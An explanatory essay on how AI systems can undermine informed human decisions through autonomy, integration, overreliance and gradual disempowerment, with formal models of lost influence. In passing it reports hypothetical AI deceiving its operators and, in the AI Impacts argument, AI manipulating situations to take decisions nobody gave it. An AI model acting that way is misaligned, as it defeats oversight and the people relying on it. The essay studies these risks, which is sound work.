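# How AI can undermine informed human decision-making without outperforming people at everything

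## What an informed human decision requires, and how it can be lost

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can weaken people's control over important decisions without being better than people at most tasks. This can happen when a system is faster or cheaper than the staff it works beside, when people trust it more than its record warrants, or when it acts before anyone has understood the matter. Researchers in AI safety, public policy and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined parts of this problem. They disagree about how separate it is from the better-known worry about machines that surpass people at everything. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some comes from using "control" to mean several different things, so it helps to examine the parts of a single decision first.

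Suppose an official in a benefits office uses software that reads each claim, pulls records from the tax and housing registers, works out whether the claimant qualifies and drafts a letter. She opens the draft and clicks "approve" or "return". She handles 400 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Legally, she decides every claim, and her name is on the letters.

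A person makes an informed decision when they have the relevant information, understand it, and have time to weigh it, real alternatives, and the authority to choose among them. Any of these five conditions can fail while the others hold.

The official can have experience, time and the freedom to refuse, and still decide wrongly because she lacks information. If the tax register has merged two people with the same name and the draft shows only a total income, she will cut off the wrong family, because nothing on her screen points to the error.

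A person can lack understanding even when the facts are available. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes a lawyer who used the chatbot ChatGPT to research a court brief. Many of the precedents it supplied did not exist. He had reportedly asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. He told the judge he had not known that its content could be false. He had full authority over his brief and could have checked the cases in any legal database, but he did not understand how far he could trust the tool's answers. His mistake is an example of overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong and the person could have known that it was.

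The 72 seconds put in doubt whether officials have enough time. A lack of real alternatives is easier to overlook. If the office has let its manual assessors go, the "return" button may send a claim to a queue that nobody staffs, leaving the claimant without money for months. In that case, an official who doubts a draft may reasonably approve it anyway. Finally, an official may see the error, know the right answer and have time to correct it, but lack the authority to do so because the rules make the software's result binding and allow her only to add a note to the file.

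The five conditions are harder to separate in practice, where too little time soon leads to too little understanding. The official's predecessor, who had a stack of paper files and a quota, didn't meet all five either. A fair comparison is between the new arrangement and what people actually did before it. Software can also improve one condition while damaging another. Willis and colleagues themselves expect AI to bring information to more people and to catch some human errors.

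A defender of the software could also reply that nobody can decide everything in person, and that a minister who knows the system's error rate, has compared it with the human one and can switch the system off next month has made an informed decision about all 400 claims at once. That seems right, but the five conditions then apply to the decision to delegate. That decision doesn't meet them if the minister bought the system on the vendor's figures alone, or if after two years no one is left who can assess a claim by hand. In the second case, deskilling, the decline of a person's ability to do or judge a task that a system now does, has left the minister with no alternative to the system, so delegating is no longer a choice.

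### Capability, autonomy and integration

Whether the official keeps control of her decision depends on the software's autonomy and integration as well as its capability. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, usually measured against people. Autonomy is how much it does without a person choosing or approving each step. Integration is how extensively it is connected to tools, data, accounts and other automated systems, through which its outputs take effect.

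These properties have different origins. Developers produce capability, and testers can measure it in a laboratory. Autonomy is a permission, which the benefits office grants by deleting the approval step. That might take an afternoon, and it doesn't make the software any better at reading payslips. Integration depends mostly on technical connections and contracts. An organisation with a backlog and a tight budget can therefore give a mediocre system a great deal of autonomy and connect it to all its other systems.

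Willis and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital Group, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a glitch in its new high-speed trading software. Nobody had detected the glitch before the system went live. The software had almost none of a person's general abilities, but it could place orders in a real market very quickly.

Autonomy and integration can also vary independently. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools, may run for hours without approval inside a properly sealed test environment, where its mistakes end with the test. In the benefits office, an official may have to sign off on every fraud score, but the signed score may then go to the tax authority, the landlord and the bank.

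In practice the three tend to rise together, because people give more latitude to systems that perform well. Willis and colleagues name several drivers of risk: systems become more capable, people place them "in positions of increasing influence and control", and competition hurries both developers and adopters. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, says that growth in AI's capabilities and autonomy may amplify its impact, with an irreversible loss of human control among the possible results. The three are logically separate, but an increase in capability can still lead to increases in the other two.

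### Grading automation and performance

Two classifications make the separation precise. The older one comes from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) was written to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

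For the choice of action, they used a ten-step scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At step 1 the person gets no help. The computer offers a full set of options at step 2, a short list at step 3, and a single suggestion at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At steps 7 to 9 it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at step 7, but only on request at step 8 and only when its program calls for it at step 9. At step 10 it acts and takes no account of the person.

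When each stage has its own grade, the benefits office's choice of outcome sits at step 5, the middle of the scale, and a manager could truthfully report that a human approves every decision. But the software does nearly all the gathering and analysis, and the official's approval rests on both. Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Their main test of a design was its effect on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

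The model is useful for describing systems but has a weaker record of predicting behavior. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions diverge from observation in real settings. We can tell from a grade of 5 who must act before a letter goes out, but we have to observe how carefully that person reads the draft.

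The newer classification, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), directly rates the capability of AI systems. It tracks progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. These ratings can apply to a narrow set of tasks or a wide range. For a wide range, the rating is the minimum level the system reaches on most tasks, so it may do much better on some.

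In September 2023 they rated the leading chatbots "Emerging AGI", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, noted that systems from about 2024 were still at that level under the same framework. Those ratings don't apply to the systems of 2026. The framework's structure has held up better, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing systems simply into narrow and general, and propose five degrees of breadth instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes. With only two categories, it would be hard to place the benefits software, which handles only payslips, letters and medical notes.

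This scheme has a separate six-level scale for autonomy. For each level, Morris and colleagues estimate the performance needed to make it workable and give examples of its risks.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Performance at which it becomes possible or likely | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Not applicable | Those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task; AI does mundane parts | Emerging or Competent Narrow AI | Deskilling, disruption of industries |
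| 2: Consultant | AI has a substantive role when a person calls on it | Competent or Expert Narrow AI; Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Expert Narrow AI; Emerging or Competent AGI | Attachment to human-like systems, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads; the person guides or does subtasks | Exceptional Narrow AI; Expert AGI | Mass job displacement, loss of purpose |
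| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

The table lists deskilling and over-trust near the top, alongside modest autonomy and systems that are only competent at narrow tasks. By this account, people can lose the ability to judge a matter while they still have full formal control over it. People can also keep making their own decisions while using a system that outperforms them. The chess program Stockfish counts as "Superhuman Narrow AI", but a player who studies with it still chooses her own moves at the board.

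Morris and colleagues argue that an AI system's capability makes modes of use possible but does not determine which one is chosen, and that designers and users choose a mode for many reasons, including safety. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI against a common set of criteria, credits them with grading autonomy separately from performance. It also notes that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that wrote the grading scheme.

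At its upper end, though, the scheme combines the two scales again. The third column of the table estimates when people could *successfully* adopt each level of autonomy, and the definition of level 5 assumes a system that acts in line with human aims and consults someone when it should. A crude program that stops benefit payments overnight, unattended, has no proper place on such a scale. An office could still install one, and this combination of low capability and high autonomy matters most to whether the risk requires high capability.

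### In the loop, on the loop, and three ways to lose the decision

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's position as either "in the loop", meaning a person must approve an action before it happens, or "on the loop", meaning the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. If the official goes to lunch, claims wait for her when she is in the loop, but the letters still go out when she is on the loop.

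On the ten-step scale, step 5 (approval) therefore puts the human in the loop, and step 6 (the timed veto) puts the human on the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver is roughly in the loop, and an observer is roughly on it. The framework's "user" may be a human or another AI, so an approval step in a diagram doesn't prove that a person approves anything.

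Both phrases describe formal authority, not whether the person has the information, understanding, time and workable alternatives needed to make an informed decision. The official with 400 claims is in the loop all day but may not have time to assess each one.

She can lose the decision in three ways. The most obvious is removal. The office might let the software settle all claims below a certain sum without her, which automates both the choice and action stages. People can at least see removal, because someone has to change a rule or a setting, and a court or a journalist can ask who did.

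Alternatively, she may stay at her desk but be unable to judge. This can happen because the work is too fast, the analysis is opaque or her skill has faded. It can also result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, cautions that people cannot sustain awareness passively, and that reduced involvement harms both their understanding and their response time. This is a problem for a human on the loop, who must intervene quickly but gets little practice from her part in the work.

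The remaining way is selection, in which she judges well but sees only what the system has put in front of her. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive, and the software settles 9,600 and forwards 400 to her as doubtful. She could decide all 400 perfectly and still have no influence on a wrongful refusal among the other 9,600. Political scientists call this agenda control, the power over an outcome gained by choosing which options reach the deciders and in what order. It works through information gathering, the first stage of the task, which people often regard as clerical.

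Each problem needs a different remedy. Restoring an approval step addresses removal but does little for an official who cannot judge the claims. More time and clearer explanations may help her judge, but only the cases she sees. She would need something else to counter selection, such as a random sample of the claims that the software never forwarded.

### Why the loss could be catastrophic

Wrongly stopping a benefit can ruin a family, but a catastrophe for a civilisation would take either one extremely consequential decision or a great many ordinary ones. Willis and colleagues consider both routes in an assessment that responds to a 2022 act of Congress and looks 30 years ahead. They treat AI as an amplifier of other dangers, since it has no physical force of its own, and count the disempowerment of human decision-making among the slower-moving dangers.

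Their discussion of nuclear war bears most directly on autonomy. In the simplest scenario, which they consider the least likely, a badly designed system inside nuclear command and control permits or causes a detonation that no human intended. They consider inadvertent escalation, in which people keep some agency, much more likely. For instance, a decision-support system might wrongly report an incoming strike, and a leader might order retaliation. A government might also start a war deliberately because it overestimates its ability to find and destroy an enemy's weapons. They list overreliance on AI among the factors that could make nuclear war more likely. In the likelier scenarios, a person still makes the decision, but based on bad information or misplaced trust, so keeping AI autonomy low would not be enough to prevent them.

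They are more explicit about integration, writing that failures in automated finance could spread too fast for people to reverse them before large losses, and that attacks on AI in power grids could cut off hospitals. In their judgement, whether such disruptions become a global catastrophe depends on the "weaknesses and connectedness of those systems", not on revolutionary new capabilities. They write that current and near-future AI systems can add disorder to existing problems, and that this doesn't require superintelligence.

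That falls short of a forecast. The same authors find inadequate evidence that this added disorder would lead to global catastrophe within the 30 years they consider, and they call the empirical evidence on AI risk in general slight. They also use "disempowerment" to mean different things. In the summary it covers a slow loss of human decision-making, while the section headed "Global Human Disempowerment" is about takeover by a supercapable AI, for which they see no compelling evidence over the same period. The slow loss has no section of its own, so their doubts about takeover do not settle the question of gradual loss.

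Morris and colleagues, by contrast, expect most concerns about existential risk to emerge at the "Exceptional" and superintelligent levels, where a system might deceive its operators. They trace the risks of weaker systems mainly to deliberate or accidental human misuse. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because deceiving operators takes considerable ability, but even a weak system can produce a false warning that a hurried leader believes.

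MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a survey of 272 experts, names overreliance among the emerging risks. The accompanying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the panel saw at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic harm from 18 of 24 risk domains over five years if present trends continue. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than the collapse of a civilisation. The probabilities are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and the count across 24 domains doesn't provide an estimate for overreliance alone.

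The loss of informed human decision-making is harder to observe when it happens through many ordinary decisions than in a nuclear crisis. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in its functions. Writers on the subject have in mind thousands of offices like the official's, each making its own change for a sensible reason. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, point out that no single change appears catastrophic. They recommend that organisations track over time how many of the parties whose agreement settles a matter are still human, and check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

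## Arguments that the risk does not depend on superhuman AI

The argument that many small changes of this kind could end in catastrophe, even if AI never surpasses people at most things, has five premises:

1. Organisations hand decisions to AI where it is cheaper or faster than the people who used to make them.
2. Competition punishes organisations that refuse.
3. Each act of delegation is reasonable when considered by itself.
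4. Together, these acts remove people's understanding of the decisions and their means of correcting them.
5. The loss becomes hard to reverse.

Different writers supply different parts of this argument, and they disagree about how good the AI has to be.

### What each premise requires of AI

The first premise holds whenever AI is good enough for its price. Suppose the benefits office pays $5 for an official to decide a claim and 20 cents for software to do it. The official gets 2 per cent of claims wrong and the software 5 per cent, and each mistake costs the office $100 in appeals and rework. On average, a claim costs the office $7 with the official ($5 plus 2 per cent of $100) and $5.20 with the software. The office saves money by choosing the software, even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. If each mistake also costs the claimant $1,000 in missed rent and debt, the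 software is the worse choice overall, but that cost doesn't appear in the office's accounts.

The premise is weaker when mistakes are expensive. With the same figures, the software remains cheaper until its error rate reaches 6.8 per cent. If a mistake cost the office $1 million, however, a saving of $4.80 per claim would justify practically no extra mistakes, and the software would have to be about as accurate as the official. Low cost can therefore explain why organisations delegate routine decisions, or decisions whose mistakes harm someone else, but it doesn't explain well why a general would delegate the decision to fire. The pressure to delegate that decision comes from the need for speed, since a better answer is useless if it arrives too late.

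The second premise concerns competition between organisations. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that competitors will outpace anyone who refuses to let AI guide their decisions. Replacing human managers then comes to seem inevitable, although nobody set out to surrender authority. AI only has to make an organisation more competitive for this to happen. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against autonomous agents. Such a team could be more efficient than those workers even if its AI could not do the job alone.

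The benefits office has no rival, though. A budget cut might push it in the same direction, but a legislature sets the budget and can change it. The second premise is therefore weaker for public bodies than for trading firms or armies.

The third premise requires the least capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loss of control that comes through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Each manager can be right about the saving without accounting for what happens when every office makes the same decision. An office that dismisses its assessors can borrow some from the next town in an emergency, but once every office has dismissed its own, there is nobody to borrow.

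The fourth premise combines two losses, of understanding and of leverage, that require very different levels of AI capability. Software that handles only benefit claims can deskill people so that they no longer understand those claims. Loss of leverage is the main concern of Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz explains and defends their core claims in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, on his blog thezvi.

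Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. For example, a government that relies on taxes on wages needs citizens who can earn them. If its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to give those citizens a say. The pressure to replace people also spreads from one system to another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

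While a state still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, they can refuse to work, and officials have to take account of that. Claims-processing software that is merely adequate cannot remove this leverage. People would lose it only if AI could do most of the work that now depends on them.

For the fifth premise, Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. They expect people to lose the skills needed to take over again from AI. A grid has no judgement, so dependence on a technology can become hard to reverse even if the technology is no cleverer than its users.

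Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the relationship between capability and control as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the equation is shorthand and nobody can calculate a danger level from it. But it shows that the gap G can widen even if AI capabilities stay the same. For example, an office that dismisses its last experienced assessor reduces C_control without changing its software. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that control can be inadequate even if AI does not surpass people in every domain, since more limited systems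 can be hard to control when organisations use them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

### How independent of capability the risk is

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the boldest claim that the risk does not depend on superhuman AI. It considers a system that can only talk. Such a system gains influence over events as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how fast that happens. A developer might check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the check becomes outdated as the user's trust grows. The paper concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence, not intelligence. In practice, the system still needs some competence, since people would presumably abandon an adviser that was obviously wrong every day.

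Hendrycks and colleagues take a middle position. They describe AI first writing emails and handling administrative tasks, then later supervising whole departments and managing supply chains "beyond any human's capacity". People start by depending on ordinary software, but by the later stages they rely on systems that do what no person could. This account therefore gives more support to the claim that the process can begin without superhuman AI than to the claim that it can finish without it.

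Kulveit and colleagues use "incremental" to describe the pace of AI progress, not its extent, so their position is easy to misread. Their argument requires no sudden leap in capability and no coordinated grab for power by AI systems, but they expect the loss of human influence to come from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". A cheap system can be competitive without being better, so this wording leaves some room for mediocre AI, though much less because it covers "almost all" functions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, reads them as assuming AI more capable than human experts across many connected domains.

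Mowshowitz agrees with their conclusion but assumes even more than they do. He worries about a situation in which AI is more intelligent, capable and competitive than people in essentially all domains, by a growing margin. He thinks the argument holds even if AI systems do not disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or conspire. That claim is important, but it concerns AI's intentions, so a reader could accept it and still think that the danger arises only beyond human-level AI.

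*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is similarly ambiguous. It describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and therefore delegate more. This weakens people's capacity to judge, and without it they cannot contest the delegation. The paper argues that this requires neither malice nor a sudden jump in capability, but it sets the process in about 2049, in a world that already has AGI.

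In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people will give up their decisions because AI is better at making them. He assumes that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, and that people will hand over decisions until it becomes illogical to make their own and get worse results. Institutions will then resist human decision-making because AI is faster and better. He argues that all this could happen even with AI that acts in humanity's best interests.

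His examples suggest that people hand over decisions much earlier than this. Users of dating apps have grown tired of swiping through profiles, so Tinder is testing a system that chooses for them. In one survey Krook cites, 23.1 per cent of students reported having ChatGPT draft their assignments. Another study linked such use to procrastination, memory loss and lower academic performance. These people handed work over because they were tired or short of time, and at least some of them seem to have done worse as a result. Krook's evidence supports a weaker premise than the one he relies on.

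The most explicit version is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which argues for existential risk ("x-risk") in five steps. First, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions. Second, most decisions go to AI wherever competence matters. Third, AI systems also take over decisions that nobody gave them, because their superior judgement lets them manipulate situations. Fourth, people lose control of the future because AI makes most decisions. Fifth, a future outside human control turns out badly by human values.

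AI Impacts adds that the argument may also work if AI is cheaper or faster than people rather than more competent. This is true of the second step, since organisations do give work to cheap and fast systems, but not of the third, because a cheap system with poor judgement has no special ability to manipulate anyone. Without superior competence, AI could still gain control of the decisions that people give away, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to take the rest. How much AI could control this way depends on how much people would give away voluntarily, which none of these authors measures.

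### From lost judgement to catastrophe

Even if people lose control of many decisions, a catastrophe requires something more, and the simplest possibility is an error that nobody notices. Suppose the software used by every benefits office in a country has a fault that merges the tax records of people with the same name. An experienced assessor might recognise the pattern within a week. If no office employs one, the same fault could continue for two years until a newspaper exposes it, and the assessor's absence would have made it about a hundred times as harmful.

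Two years of wrongly stopped benefits would be a national scandal but far short of a global catastrophe, a distinction Sienicki and Sienicki insist on. In their analysis, harm becomes a global catastrophe only if it spreads on a large scale, attempts to intervene fail, and the damage reaches the level of a civilisation. For an existential outcome, efforts to preserve or restore what matters must also fail. Each of these transitions needs its own evidence. They note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share the same models, infrastructure or decision procedures. This would help to explain how harm spreads, but the later steps would still need evidence.

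AI can undermine informed decisions faster in a crisis, because there is little time to find a mistake. Suppose two rival states have automated the monitoring of each other's forces and some of their own alert procedures. A sensor error leads the first state's software to raise the alert level. The second state's software detects the change within seconds and raises its own. The first state's software then registers that response as further evidence of an attack. When the leaders are woken, each sees several seemingly independent signs of hostile intent that all come from one false reading. Neither system needs to be especially intelligent for this to happen. The leaders retain full authority to decide, as in RAND's scenarios of inadvertent escalation, but they lack the information and time to make an informed decision.

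Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even a state that understood this danger would keep such systems, because a modern force without AI would be outmatched and governments would feel compelled to rely on automated defences. Their own advice illustrates the pressure. They warn of authority passing gradually to machines, but they also call the careful integration of AI into command and control "increasingly essential" for military strength. They describe preserving meaningful human control there as a "wicked problem" that technical fixes alone cannot solve.

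Outsiders may struggle to see how far this process has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems and suggests that long-term studies might detect it before the worst effects occur. The case for this route therefore rests more on incentives and plausible mechanisms than on measurements.

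In the remaining route, people could permanently lose the means to change course without any single disaster occurring. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end state in which people cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable to secure what they need to survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws on Bales's distinctions between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to obtain things worth having. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future, which could happen even if people were healthy, prosperous and content.

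Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Krook thinks it would be, because he regards the loss of autonomy as a harm that no reward can make up for. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that institutions that do not need people may stop providing for them. Sienicki and Sienicki consider delegation permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way of regaining it.

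A permanent transfer of control probably requires more capable AI than the other two routes. A country run by mediocre software would keep breaking down, and people would see why they needed competent humans. The software would also depend on human technicians, who could bargain. But a population that had lost the relevant skills could be left with failing systems and nobody able to replace them. That would be hardly any better than a permanent transfer of control, though it would be closer to a collapse.

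### People have always delegated

The key counterargument that AI Impacts lists to its own case is that people do not generally seem to lose power by having software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. Engineers, for example, trust calculators they could not build, much as passengers trust pilots. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further, asking "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025).

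Mowshowitz replies that human preferences and decisions, though unequally weighted, did most to shape events, even if no committee of humanity was ever in charge. Rulers and companies needed people's cooperation, and people could withdraw it and eventually replace a system that failed them badly enough. Delegating to a pilot does not remove this dependence, because the pilot is also a person who needs to eat and can go on strike.

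The reply identifies a real difference between AI that replaces human work in general and earlier machines that replaced it in particular trades. But Kulveit and colleagues remark that the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. For the same reason, nobody has seen what happens when it disappears, so history can neither confirm nor refute their prediction.

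Cowen also expects ownership to protect people. Developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek cheaply, and he sees no reason AI should not remain decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappear, people who own capital will still receive income from it, and AI can invest that income for them. The author concedes that those owners may be only a small fraction of humanity.

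Mowshowitz replies that he has widespread ownership in mind. Even if every person and company has an obedient AI, those who insist on approving its every step lose to those who let it act without waiting for instructions. An owner might go on receiving dividends from a company whose decisions no human director understands. This seems a fair answer to the point about income, because income and informed control are different things. But the argument depends heavily on the AI being good enough to run a company unattended. Where the system still makes frequent mistakes, an owner who pays attention has an advantage.

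Cowen also doubts that AI systems in rival countries would collude against humanity. As Mowshowitz points out, Kulveit and colleagues never claim that they would, so this doubt does not weaken their argument.

### Whether people could take decisions back

A minister who regrets buying the claims software can cancel the contract. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki themselves say that delegation does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

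The reply is that each of these measures has drawbacks that grow over time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect livelihoods to depend so heavily on automated processes that stopping them would do more immediate harm than letting them run. An organisation that withdraws alone also falls behind competitors that do not. Mowshowitz doubts that rules requiring human oversight would help for long, because the overseers would know that they understood less than the system, that they were slowing it down, and that their employer might replace them if they argued.

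His doubts apply most clearly to AI that really is better. If a system was chosen because it is cheap, the straightforward remedy is to keep enough trained staff to take over and have them practise. If the benefits office spends 50 cents per claim on this, the software still costs it $5.70, compared with $7 for the official. The fifth premise is therefore true only of offices that don't spend the 50 cents, so it depends on a budget decision at least as much as on the software. But the temptation to save the money is obvious, because in a normal year the standby staff produce nothing that an auditor can see.

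### Whether better decisions are worth less control

Krook considers the objection that if AI makes better decisions than people, perhaps people should be glad to let it decide. Krook gives the strong example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which, according to insurance data, had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars. Insisting on a human driver would mean accepting many avoidable injuries for the sake of control.

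Krook responds by imagining a car with a general intelligence whose purpose is to prevent harm. On a rainy night it refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are dangerous. If people accept that, he asks, where would they draw the line in medicine, law or the choice of a career? He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers an adult's power over their own life and property to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Krook fears that AI could, for humanity's own good, put the whole human race in this position.

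His answer is persuasive only to readers who already share his view that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy. He also generalizes too quickly from driving to everything else. Passengers can compare accident rates, know what they are giving up, and can still choose where to go, which is much closer to informed delegation than to conservatorship. His imagined car differs because it also decides whether the journey is worth the risk, which no one can determine from accident statistics.

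The objection is strongest against the versions of the argument that assume superior AI, because people get better decisions in return for losing control only in those versions. Waymo's safety record does not defend the benefits office, which accepted more mistakes to save money. As systems improve, the loss of control becomes easier to justify but also harder to undo.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

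Jedlička offers the most thorough criticism. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues alongside one by Kasirzadeh, who expects lesser harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. In his reading, the feedback loops in both accounts only make matters worse. Neither includes negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that slows or stops its cause, and both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

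People have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machinery in the Luddite revolt of 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. More recently, American film and television writers went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He also cites the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people who believe they are losing a valued freedom are motivated to restore it. He expects the outcome to vary by region because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Disempowerment could follow a single global course only if all of them failed in the same way.

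This challenges the second and fifth premises. Those who refuse to delegate lose out to competitors only if law and organised labour allow it, and people can reverse a loss they are willing to fight over. Jedlička's objection is more credible because he doesn't predict that resistance will win. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a suppressed movement may leave the existing order stronger. He describes lock-in, in which sunk costs and established routines make early choices hard to undo, and imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that people could still lose control permanently.

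Defenders of the gradual scenarios have a partial reply. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to resist, for example by using the state to protect their economic position, but think companies will use their growing wealth to influence the state. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues also expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to contain a revolt. Both suggestions are possible, but neither includes an estimate of how often such resistance would fail, and containing a revolt would again require fairly capable AI.

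People also have to notice a loss before they can resist it. Jedlička's examples mostly concern jobs and wages, where the loss is obvious to those affected. The benefits official keeps her job and still approves the drafts, so she may not realise that she can no longer judge them. The claimants see only a letter with her name on it. The mechanisms Jedlička describes could therefore slow the replacement of workers considerably but do much less to protect the judgement of those who remain.

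## Formal models of lost influence and limited attention

An official who approves drafts she can no longer judge is still listed as a decision-maker, so it is hard to tell how much influence she has lost. Several researchers have built mathematical models of parts of this problem. To build a model, they have to define influence and state how good the AI must be for people to lose it, though the model can't show that people are losing it.

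### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux define influence with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to decide. For example, if a contract needs the signatures of any two of a company's three directors, each pair of directors is a minimal decisive coalition.

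They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. They also describe three pathways by which people lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions. The third pathway is agenda control by AI systems.

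A hypothetical five-member committee illustrates what the metrics detect. It decides by majority, so any of the ten possible groups of three members can settle a matter. The committee then replaces its human members with AI systems, one at a time.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
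| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing one of the five members with an AI system removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. After the second replacement, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can decide without an AI system only if all three of them agree. After the third, the AI systems can settle any matter by themselves, even though people still belong to nine of the ten coalitions. The number of all-human coalitions therefore falls most with the first replacement, while the number of all-AI coalitions stays at zero until the third.

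If the committee instead loses two members and replaces neither, three people remain and any two of them can decide. The minimal coalitions are smaller, and there are three of them instead of ten. Every member is still human, so an observer who watched only for AI members would miss the loss.

The counts also treat each member as an independent voter. Suppose two of the five members are AI systems that run on the same model and always vote together. They lose only when all three people oppose them. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, that happens one time in eight, so the pair is on the winning side 87.5 per cent of the time. In a committee of five independent voters, each member is on the winning side about 69 per cent of the time.

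These figures don't depend on the AI's capability. The table would be the same if the AI members voted at random, because it records who has authority, not how well they use it. The coalition model therefore supports the view that people can lose influence to mediocre systems, provided someone gives those systems a vote.

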